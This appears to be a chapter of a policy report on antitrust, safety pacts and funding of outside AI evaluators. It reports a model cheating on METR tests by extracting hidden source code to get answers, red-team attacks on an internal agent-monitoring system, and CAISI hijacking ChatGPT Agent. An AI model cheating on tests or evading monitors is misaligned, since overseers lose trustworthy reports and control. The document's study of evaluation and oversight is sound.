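Companies that want to share warnings about attacks can look to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to Mondaq, the statement concerns technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and it doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Congress protected this kind of sharing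 by statute in 2015, but ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were helping to delay a long-term renewal of the law.

Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) describes how the department relaunched the programme on 8 July and then, on 5 August, withdrew a letter it had sent to Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987. A letter's protection may therefore end, even after decades. A letter can also take months to obtain, and it doesn't prevent customers or competitors from suing.

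Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price pointed out that officials had known of the scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. Developers would have the same difficulty if they agreed to slow down because a minister had privately urged them to.

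The legal uncertainty affects what AI developers are willing to discuss with each other. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have not replaced them. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter *distillation*, which is training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. The Forum's members would benefit from looser rules, but his account is plausible, since a company's lawyers have little to gain by approving a conversation that might lead to a lawsuit.

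### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his pacing essay, four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed such a lawsuit in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argue that the four companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their objection that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This objection closely follows the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

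The plaintiffs seek triple damages for everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription since 12 September, the day the essay appeared. They also want the court to forbid joint limits on development speed, computing power and release dates, as Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) explains. Each company would remain free to slow down by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need for caution but call the joint plan a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

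The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the sequence they rely on. Amodei wrote in an essay that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the other executives' endorsements as acceptance. They also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk.

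*Interstate Circuit* shows that competitors can reach an unlawful agreement by responding to an open invitation. But the distributors in that case all adopted specific restrictions, whereas the AI executives mostly endorsed a general idea and did not publicly agree on a date, a model or a limit on computing power. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before they can demand a company's internal documents. Lehane's confirmation is probably their best fact, but the joint work seems to have been on the planned standards body, and developing a standard is different from agreeing to slow down. The request for a waiver is weak evidence too, because companies also ask for legal clearance when they are trying to obey the law.

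The claim for damages is also hard to support because the plaintiffs would have to identify improvements that subscribers missed because of the agreement, and they sued when the agreement was, by their own account, less than a week old. If they could prove a loss, the damages might be large. For example, if 10 million subscribers had each lost $5, the companies would owe $150 million after tripling. The request for a court order is easier to support because the plaintiffs need only show a threat of harm.

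No court had ruled on the allegations when Arab48 described the case on 21 September, and no ruling appears to have been reported since. Even a weak case may make developers more cautious about meeting. The case also shows that competition law treats outsiders unequally. Subscribers can sue because a slowdown might give them worse products, but a hospital that the same slowdown would protect has no comparable way to defend the slowdown.

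### The dispute over an exemption

In July, before Amodei's essay, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information about serious AI security risks, such as the theft of a model, help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks.

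In both cases, companies that used the exemption would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that security was the only purpose of all but an insubstantial part of what they did. Before a joint delay, they would have to describe the risk and the planned restriction to the Justice Department. The department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase security risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful company take the lead.

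These conditions are stricter than the word "exemption" suggests, but the bill has gaps. Companies must notify the department but do not need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or limit on how long a delay can last. The department would have to keep the notices secret, so a start-up might never learn why several larger companies had changed their plans at once.

The bill also treats boycotts unevenly. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price fixing, market allocation and boycotts among the things that stay illegal. But the text of the bill states this only for information sharing, not for agreed delays. It also does not expressly limit those delays to the companies' own models. Members might therefore agree to withhold computing power from a competitor they considered reckless and claim the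 exemption. A court could well reject the claim because their purpose was not exclusively security, but Congress could easily settle the matter by applying the ban on boycotts to both kinds of cooperation.

Supporters of the bill argue that a statute is needed because guidance from federal agencies doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Just Security gives the example of several developers that would like to let the government examine their models for longer than the 30 days in the president's voluntary scheme. Each might fear falling behind if it waited alone, but an agreement to wait together could break the law. The article's writers advised the bill's sponsors, and Google is among the endorsers listed in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). These ties to the bill don't make the example less realistic.

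AIP's legislative tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action on the bill beyond its introduction. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption seems to have dropped out during later negotiations, and it is unclear whether the final text will include it.

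Antitrust officials have shown little enthusiasm. Mondaq collects the main statements from September:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the two together to keep out competitors.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation. He promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a specific concern.
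- Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products.
- Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under Biden, said that companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate safety cooperation was already lawful.

Others distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology companies fear it would strengthen the largest ones. The scope of the request may have added to the suspicion. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

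In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which quotes a panel of antitrust experts it did not name. Most of those quoted opposed a statutory exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited *Professional Engineers* in doubting that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all, and feared that doing so would allow every other social goal to be weighed too. A third thought the government should simply regulate AI in advance.

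The critics are persuasive about warnings, shared tests and research, for which clear guidance would probably be enough, but less so about a joint slowdown. Kanter says the law permits legitimate cooperation, but developers can't tell from that whether an agreed delay would qualify. The product laws Khan cites mostly apply after someone has been hurt. If a slowdown is worth having, a statute will have to authorise or order it. A statute that only requires companies to notify the Justice Department would give the public very little control over a decision that affects the whole market.

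### What safety rules cost a small developer

A safety rule can harm competition even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a standards body requires tests that cost $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million, which may be more than its entire profit. The rule could drive the smaller company out of business and leave the larger one with one fewer competitor.

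If hospitals and banks buy only certified models, a small company that wants to sell to them has to take the certification tests, even if nobody forces it to. Delay can hurt the company as much as the testing fee does, because a company with nine months of cash cannot wait six months for a place in the testing queue.

One remedy is to scale the duties. The draft federal bill of June 2026 required audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the company with $50 million would have been exempt (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Under its successor, the FRONTIER Act, audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Companies that only use other developers' AI tools would have the lightest duties (Saxena,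 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Exempting small companies is risky because a model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous whether its developer earns $50 million or $50 billion. It would be safer to choose the tests based on a model's capabilities and charge each company according to its revenue. If the two developers in the example shared the $20 million cost of their tests in proportion to revenue, the small one would pay only about $20,000. The large one would pay the rest, which is only about 0.04% of its revenue. It might reasonably resent the subsidy, but it would also benefit if the tests prevented a disaster that turned the public against AI.

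Open membership can also help outsiders. A start-up outside the Frontier Model Forum misses the Forum's warnings about jailbreaks, which leaves the start-up's customers less safe. The Forum could share urgent warnings with any developer that agreed to keep them confidential, without giving every developer a seat on its board.

American law doesn't require every association to admit everyone. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. The Forum can therefore be fairly selective as long as developers can compete without it. If the planned Standards Authority issued certificates that customers insisted on, it would have much less freedom to turn companies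 away.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

The terms of an agreement are easier to check than its members' motives.

| Question | More like a safety agreement | More like a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What do the members promise? | A minimum that any of them may exceed | A limit that none of them may exceed |
| Why do they delay a model? | It has failed a published test for a specific danger | They want the market to move more slowly |
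| What do they tell each other? | Flaws, attacks and test methods | Prices, spending plans and release dates |
| Who judges a competitor's model? | Staff with no stake in the result | Employees of the other members |
| How does a newcomer get in? | It meets published conditions and can appeal | The members invite it |
| When does a restriction end? | On a set date, unless new evidence justifies renewal | When the members choose |

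The table does not measure whether an agreement is strong enough to protect the public, and a court could uphold one that is too weak. The rows also differ in importance. The Forum's exchange of warnings has a closed membership, but it leaves every company free to compete, so it probably does little harm to competition. A joint pause limits what every member may do, even if membership is open.

Developers could remove much of the problem by agreeing on a test to pass before release instead of a length of time to wait. If they all promised not to release a model until it passed the same cybersecurity test, a company with better safety researchers might pass in two months while its competitor needed five. The first company would reach the market sooner and profit from being careful. Under a flat six-month pause, both would have to wait until the same day. If the danger is serious enough to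 require a flat pause anyway, a legislature can order one. Each company would then be obeying the law, with no agreement between them for Section 1 to forbid.

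## Evaluation bodies: who pays and who grants access

Developers that promise to hold back a model until it passes a safety test have an obvious interest in the result. An outside evaluator is therefore easier to believe than a developer testing its own model, provided that the evaluator can see enough to find problems and can report them without losing its access or income. In 2026 outside evaluators generally needed developers' permission to examine their models, and developers also paid some of them.

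### One evaluation from start to finish

In June METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

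OpenAI kept some control at every step.

| Step | What happened | What OpenAI controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | OpenAI agreed to an outside evaluation by METR | Whether to have one, and by whom |
| Access | METR could use the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning; OpenAI also answered a questionnaire | Which versions and records METR saw |
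| Payment | METR took no fee, but it uses free tokens (units of model use that developers normally sell) | Whether to keep supplying tokens |
| Publication | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text | Any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information |
| Release | METR published its opinion | The whole decision |

OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text of METR's evaluation only for confidential material. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result of this check. It also warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight that the public could rely on.

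A developer's right to approve a report can affect the report even if the developer never uses that right, because the evaluator wants to be invited back. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. They stood by their findings, but according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

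The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve its publication, but any of them could leave the project silently before agreeing to the use of its non-public information. Suppose five companies join such a project and the two with the worst results leave. The published report would cover only the three with better results, and readers would not know that the other two had taken part. Publishing the list of participants at the start would be a simple remedy.

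That autumn Anthropic gave METR far more access. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

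Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too. This is a reasonable safety concern, but he also called the information commercially sensitive, and readers can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction. Letting a second evaluator check the unredacted version would help.

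METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. METR gave a good reason for this in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a later model misbehaves less, its training may have made it safer or only taught it to avoid detection, and an ordinary pre-release test can't show which.

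Amodei and Altman promised this kind of access in September, before anyone had written the contracts. Amodei said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for the article in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

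The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder to compare developers, and comparing them is one of the main reasons for sharing an evaluator.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR in mid-October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a scheme with three tiers. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, apart from redactions that they may dispute in public.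 METR is in the highest tier, which adds access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce is examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions.

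| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | A separate, defined task for each assessor |
| Staff and time | Six METR employees, with office space and company hardware | Six people from Apollo for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI approves the employees whom Apollo may interview |
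| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can redact; Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |

Neither company has announced that an embedded evaluator may stop a release.

Researchers quickly pointed out that OpenAI's terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can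 approve each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed.

Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the claim or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says her team skipped a safety test, for instance, Apollo might establish this from the test records. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, but it works badly when the engineer's memory is the only evidence, as it may well be if nobody wrote down the decision to skip the test.

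The most serious gap is in what the assessors check. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but notes that none covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the main purpose of embedding evaluators in Amodei's plan, and METR's access at Anthropic comes much closer to serving that purpose.

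Even limited access can produce useful results. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and in October they reported several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found new ones. Persistence can also matter. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI originally planned for the researchers to spend two days on site, but they spent six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

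### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In a joint letter, the three dismissed researchers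 urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. They also warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes in full. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter mentioned, and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They also said the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

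Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the evidence. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule that was too strict for people whose job was to inform an investigator. The effect on evaluators is much the same whoever is right, because an employee who doesn't know what she may disclose will probably tell an evaluator less than she is allowed to.

OpenAI could reduce the damage by giving employees a written list of what they may share with assessors. Private interviews, which METR proposed in October, would help too. In a public letter, more than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have asked developers to protect people from retaliation as a minimum condition for these evaluations.

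### Fees, donations and public money

Developers can pay an evaluator directly. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and said it would fund the work, according to CNBC (2026). Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, so Accenture could lose more than the evaluation fee if the report is harsh. Auditors have had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A group of AI evaluators has proposed a similar rule in an open letter.

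Anthropic doesn't defend direct payment as a permanent solution. It said in its announcement that, in the long term, the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

METR relies on donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts. In August it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It needs a good deal of money because it competes with the developers for staff, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*.

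Because donations fund METR, it can publish a harsh report without losing a fee. But it still needs access from the companies it assesses, and it uses a significant quantity of free tokens from them. Donors also choose which dangers to investigate. If they care mostly about losing control of AI, an evaluator that studies fraud or discrimination may struggle to find money, and voters cannot change that.

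Governments can pay for evaluations too. The UK AI Security Institute, which is also one of METR's donors, reported funding of about £66 million a year in 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has much less. ChinaTalk puts CAISI's funding at $10 million. If that figure is right, METR raised about seven times as much in half a year, though METR may spend the money over several years.

Both institutes are publicly funded but still need developers' permission to test models, because they work under voluntary agreements. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that in 2024 the two companies agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to new models before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks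 on a computer. CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and built an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take control of the computer systems that the agent could use.

A government evaluator can share secret intelligence about attackers with a developer and doesn't need the developer's business. But governments have their own interests, because they buy AI models and want their AI industries to grow. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) describes a body meant both to build trust in AI and to help the economy grow. These aims could conflict if an honest report damaged a British company. A government might also press its evaluators to be harder on a developer that had annoyed it, which is a realistic concern after the Defense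 Department's treatment of Anthropic.

Governments can also hire private evaluators, whose owners may change. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, which supplies training data, as the first outside evaluator to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* explains that this would open voluntary testing to smaller developers, which could decide whether to share the results. Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, so a start-up that used the service would then have been showing its model to a company partly owned by a competitor.

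### What happened when bond issuers paid for their ratings

Credit rating agencies tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. For most of the twentieth century, investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' publications. Moody's began to charge the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared once both agencies did.

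The arrangement did far more damage in the 2000s, when banks sold securities backed by thousands of home loans. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, so a more cautious agency would have lost business to the others. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating. Fees were only part of the cause, since the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

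AI evaluators aren't under this much commercial pressure yet, because a developer can sell its models without a certificate. The pressure would grow if hospitals and banks required one. A developer might then ask three evaluators about their methods and hire the most lenient.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to securities, so that banks could no longer choose the agencies themselves. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, to be made after a study, and the commission never set up the board. When the Senate voted, an experiment in India was already testing much the same idea on factories.

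### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. If a plant broke the limits, the board could close it or cut off its electricity.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to change this, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

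- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, above the going rate, so that the plant could not reward a kind report or punish a harsh one.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditors' visits and repeated about a fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

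The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but according to the engineers' measurements, 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they told the truth much more often at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest people.

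In a separate survey at the end of the experiment, the plants under the new system also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). The improvement was modest and came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which the board was most likely to punish. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

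Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed. But it is unusually good evidence that competent professionals will give false reports if the company they inspect can replace them, and that the same people will report much more honestly when it can't.

AI developers could copy some of this fairly easily. They could pay into a common pool in proportion to revenue, and an independent office could use the money to hire evaluators on multi-year contracts. The office could also ask another team to repeat one evaluation in five on the same version of the model. If an evaluator falsified ten reports, there would then be about an 89% chance that at least one of them would be rechecked (1 − 0.8^10).

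Random assignment would be harder because AI has only a handful of frontier developers and few organisations able to examine them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. With four qualified evaluators, the result of a draw would not be much of a surprise, and a developer might object that one of them had just come from a competitor. Allowing the developer to reject an evaluator only for a stated conflict of interest would still be an improvement.

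Pollution is also much easier to measure. Two engineers who test the same chimney should get similar readings, but METR alone got both 11 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating. Paying AI evaluators to agree with a re-check might therefore discourage them from looking for dangers the other team missed. It would be better to re-check whether they ran the tests they described and reported the results accurately.

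The biggest difference is that the Pollution Control Board had legal power over the plants. Its auditors did not need an invitation, and a bad report could lead to a closure. The fall in pollution probably depended on that power. If developers copied only the payment scheme, the public might get more honest reports, but developers could still release models that received bad ones.

### Subsidy: between agreement and mandate

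A government that wants more evaluation can offer developers a *subsidy* instead of ordering them to comply. A subsidy is public money, or something else of value, that a government provides to encourage an activity. Suppose an outside evaluation would bring a developer benefits worth 1, but the delay and staff time would be a loss of 4. The developer would refuse. If the government added benefits worth 4, such as free computing time or secret warnings about attackers, the developer would gain 1 by accepting. It could still refuse, and would then be no worse off than before.

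A subsidy therefore imposes less on developers than a mandate does. But taxpayers can't refuse to pay for it, so somebody has to justify the expense to them. A purely private agreement doesn't raise this problem.

Cash is unlikely to persuade the largest developers. A $100 million grant would be only 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but it would greatly increase most evaluators' budgets. Governments can probably achieve more by paying evaluators and by offering developers things that money can't easily buy, such as intelligence about attackers.

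Sematech is the best-known American consortium funded jointly by companies and government. Fourteen American chip makers founded it in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. Congress contributed about $100 million a year through the Defense Department, and the members were to provide at least as much. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and sent some of its engineers to work at the consortium in Austin, Texas.

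Sematech's members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they were reluctant to share their most valuable knowledge. Sematech soon put more of its effort into helping their equipment suppliers. AI developers would probably be just as reluctant, but a shared testing laboratory would require them to share less knowledge than a shared research programme would.

American chip makers recovered in the early 1990s, though economists disagree about how much credit Sematech deserves. In 1994 its board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996. By then the government had spent more than $800 million. The consortium continued, funded by its members' fees, and later admitted foreign companies.

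Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) that membership in the consortium had reduced the companies' own research spending by about 9%, or roughly $300 million a year. They thought this was probably because members no longer duplicated each other's work. If so, the consortium was useful, but its members were saving enough to have paid for it themselves.

Ending the subsidy made sense for Sematech, whose members wanted what it produced. Developers may not want to pay an evaluator that sometimes reports unfavorable findings about them. If a government founded an evaluation body and then withdrew its money, the body would have to seek fees from the companies it examined, and could end up in the same position as the credit rating agencies. A consortium that shares safety research could reasonably lose its subsidy after a few years, but an evaluator needs permanent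 independent funding, such as a compulsory levy on developers.

### Conditions, and who benefits

When Congress funded Sematech, it required that federal money cover no more than half the cost, that an advisory council with government members review the plans, and that independent auditors examine the accounts every year. Taxpayers who fund an AI evaluation body could ask for at least as much. They could also expect it to publish the tests they paid for, except where publication would help an attacker, and to report how many serious flaws developers fixed.

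The US government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the government had required organisations it funded to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court ruled that this requirement violated the First Amendment. The government could therefore require a subsidised evaluator to test models for help with cyberattacks, but not to declare that American models are the safest in the world.

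Refusing a subsidy should also cost a developer no more than the subsidy itself, or the offer becomes a threat.

Subsidies can favour established companies even when the conditions are reasonable. Under Sematech's fee scale, a company with $20 million in sales would have paid the minimum of $1 million, or 5% of sales. One with $3 billion would have paid the maximum of $15 million, or 0.5%. T. J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chip maker Cypress Semiconductor, complained that taxpayers were helping his larger competitors, and that the consortium's contracts let members buy new equipment before anyone else.

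An AI testing body could repeat this mistake if its large members designed tests around their own models, or saw the results months before other developers. The government could fund the body on the condition that every developer gets the tests on the same day. It could also pay the testing costs of small companies whose models have dangerous capabilities, so that the largest developers aren't paying for a start-up's tests and the start-up has one less reason to avoid them.

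## Private bodies with public powers

An evaluator that needs a developer's invitation can do little about a developer that doesn't invite it. A government could test models itself and punish companies that refuse. It could also let the industry create, pay for and staff a private body, and require every company to obey it. American stockbrokers have worked under such a body for decades, and several 2026 plans for an AI regulator copied it.

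### How FINRA regulates brokers

A *self-regulatory organisation* is a private body, usually funded by its industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a public supervisor. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation with more than 3,000 brokerage firms as members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it.

Federal law requires brokers who sell shares to the public to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. FINRA can't pick its members as a club would, because the U.S. Code requires it to admit any registered broker, with some exceptions for firms with a record of serious misconduct.

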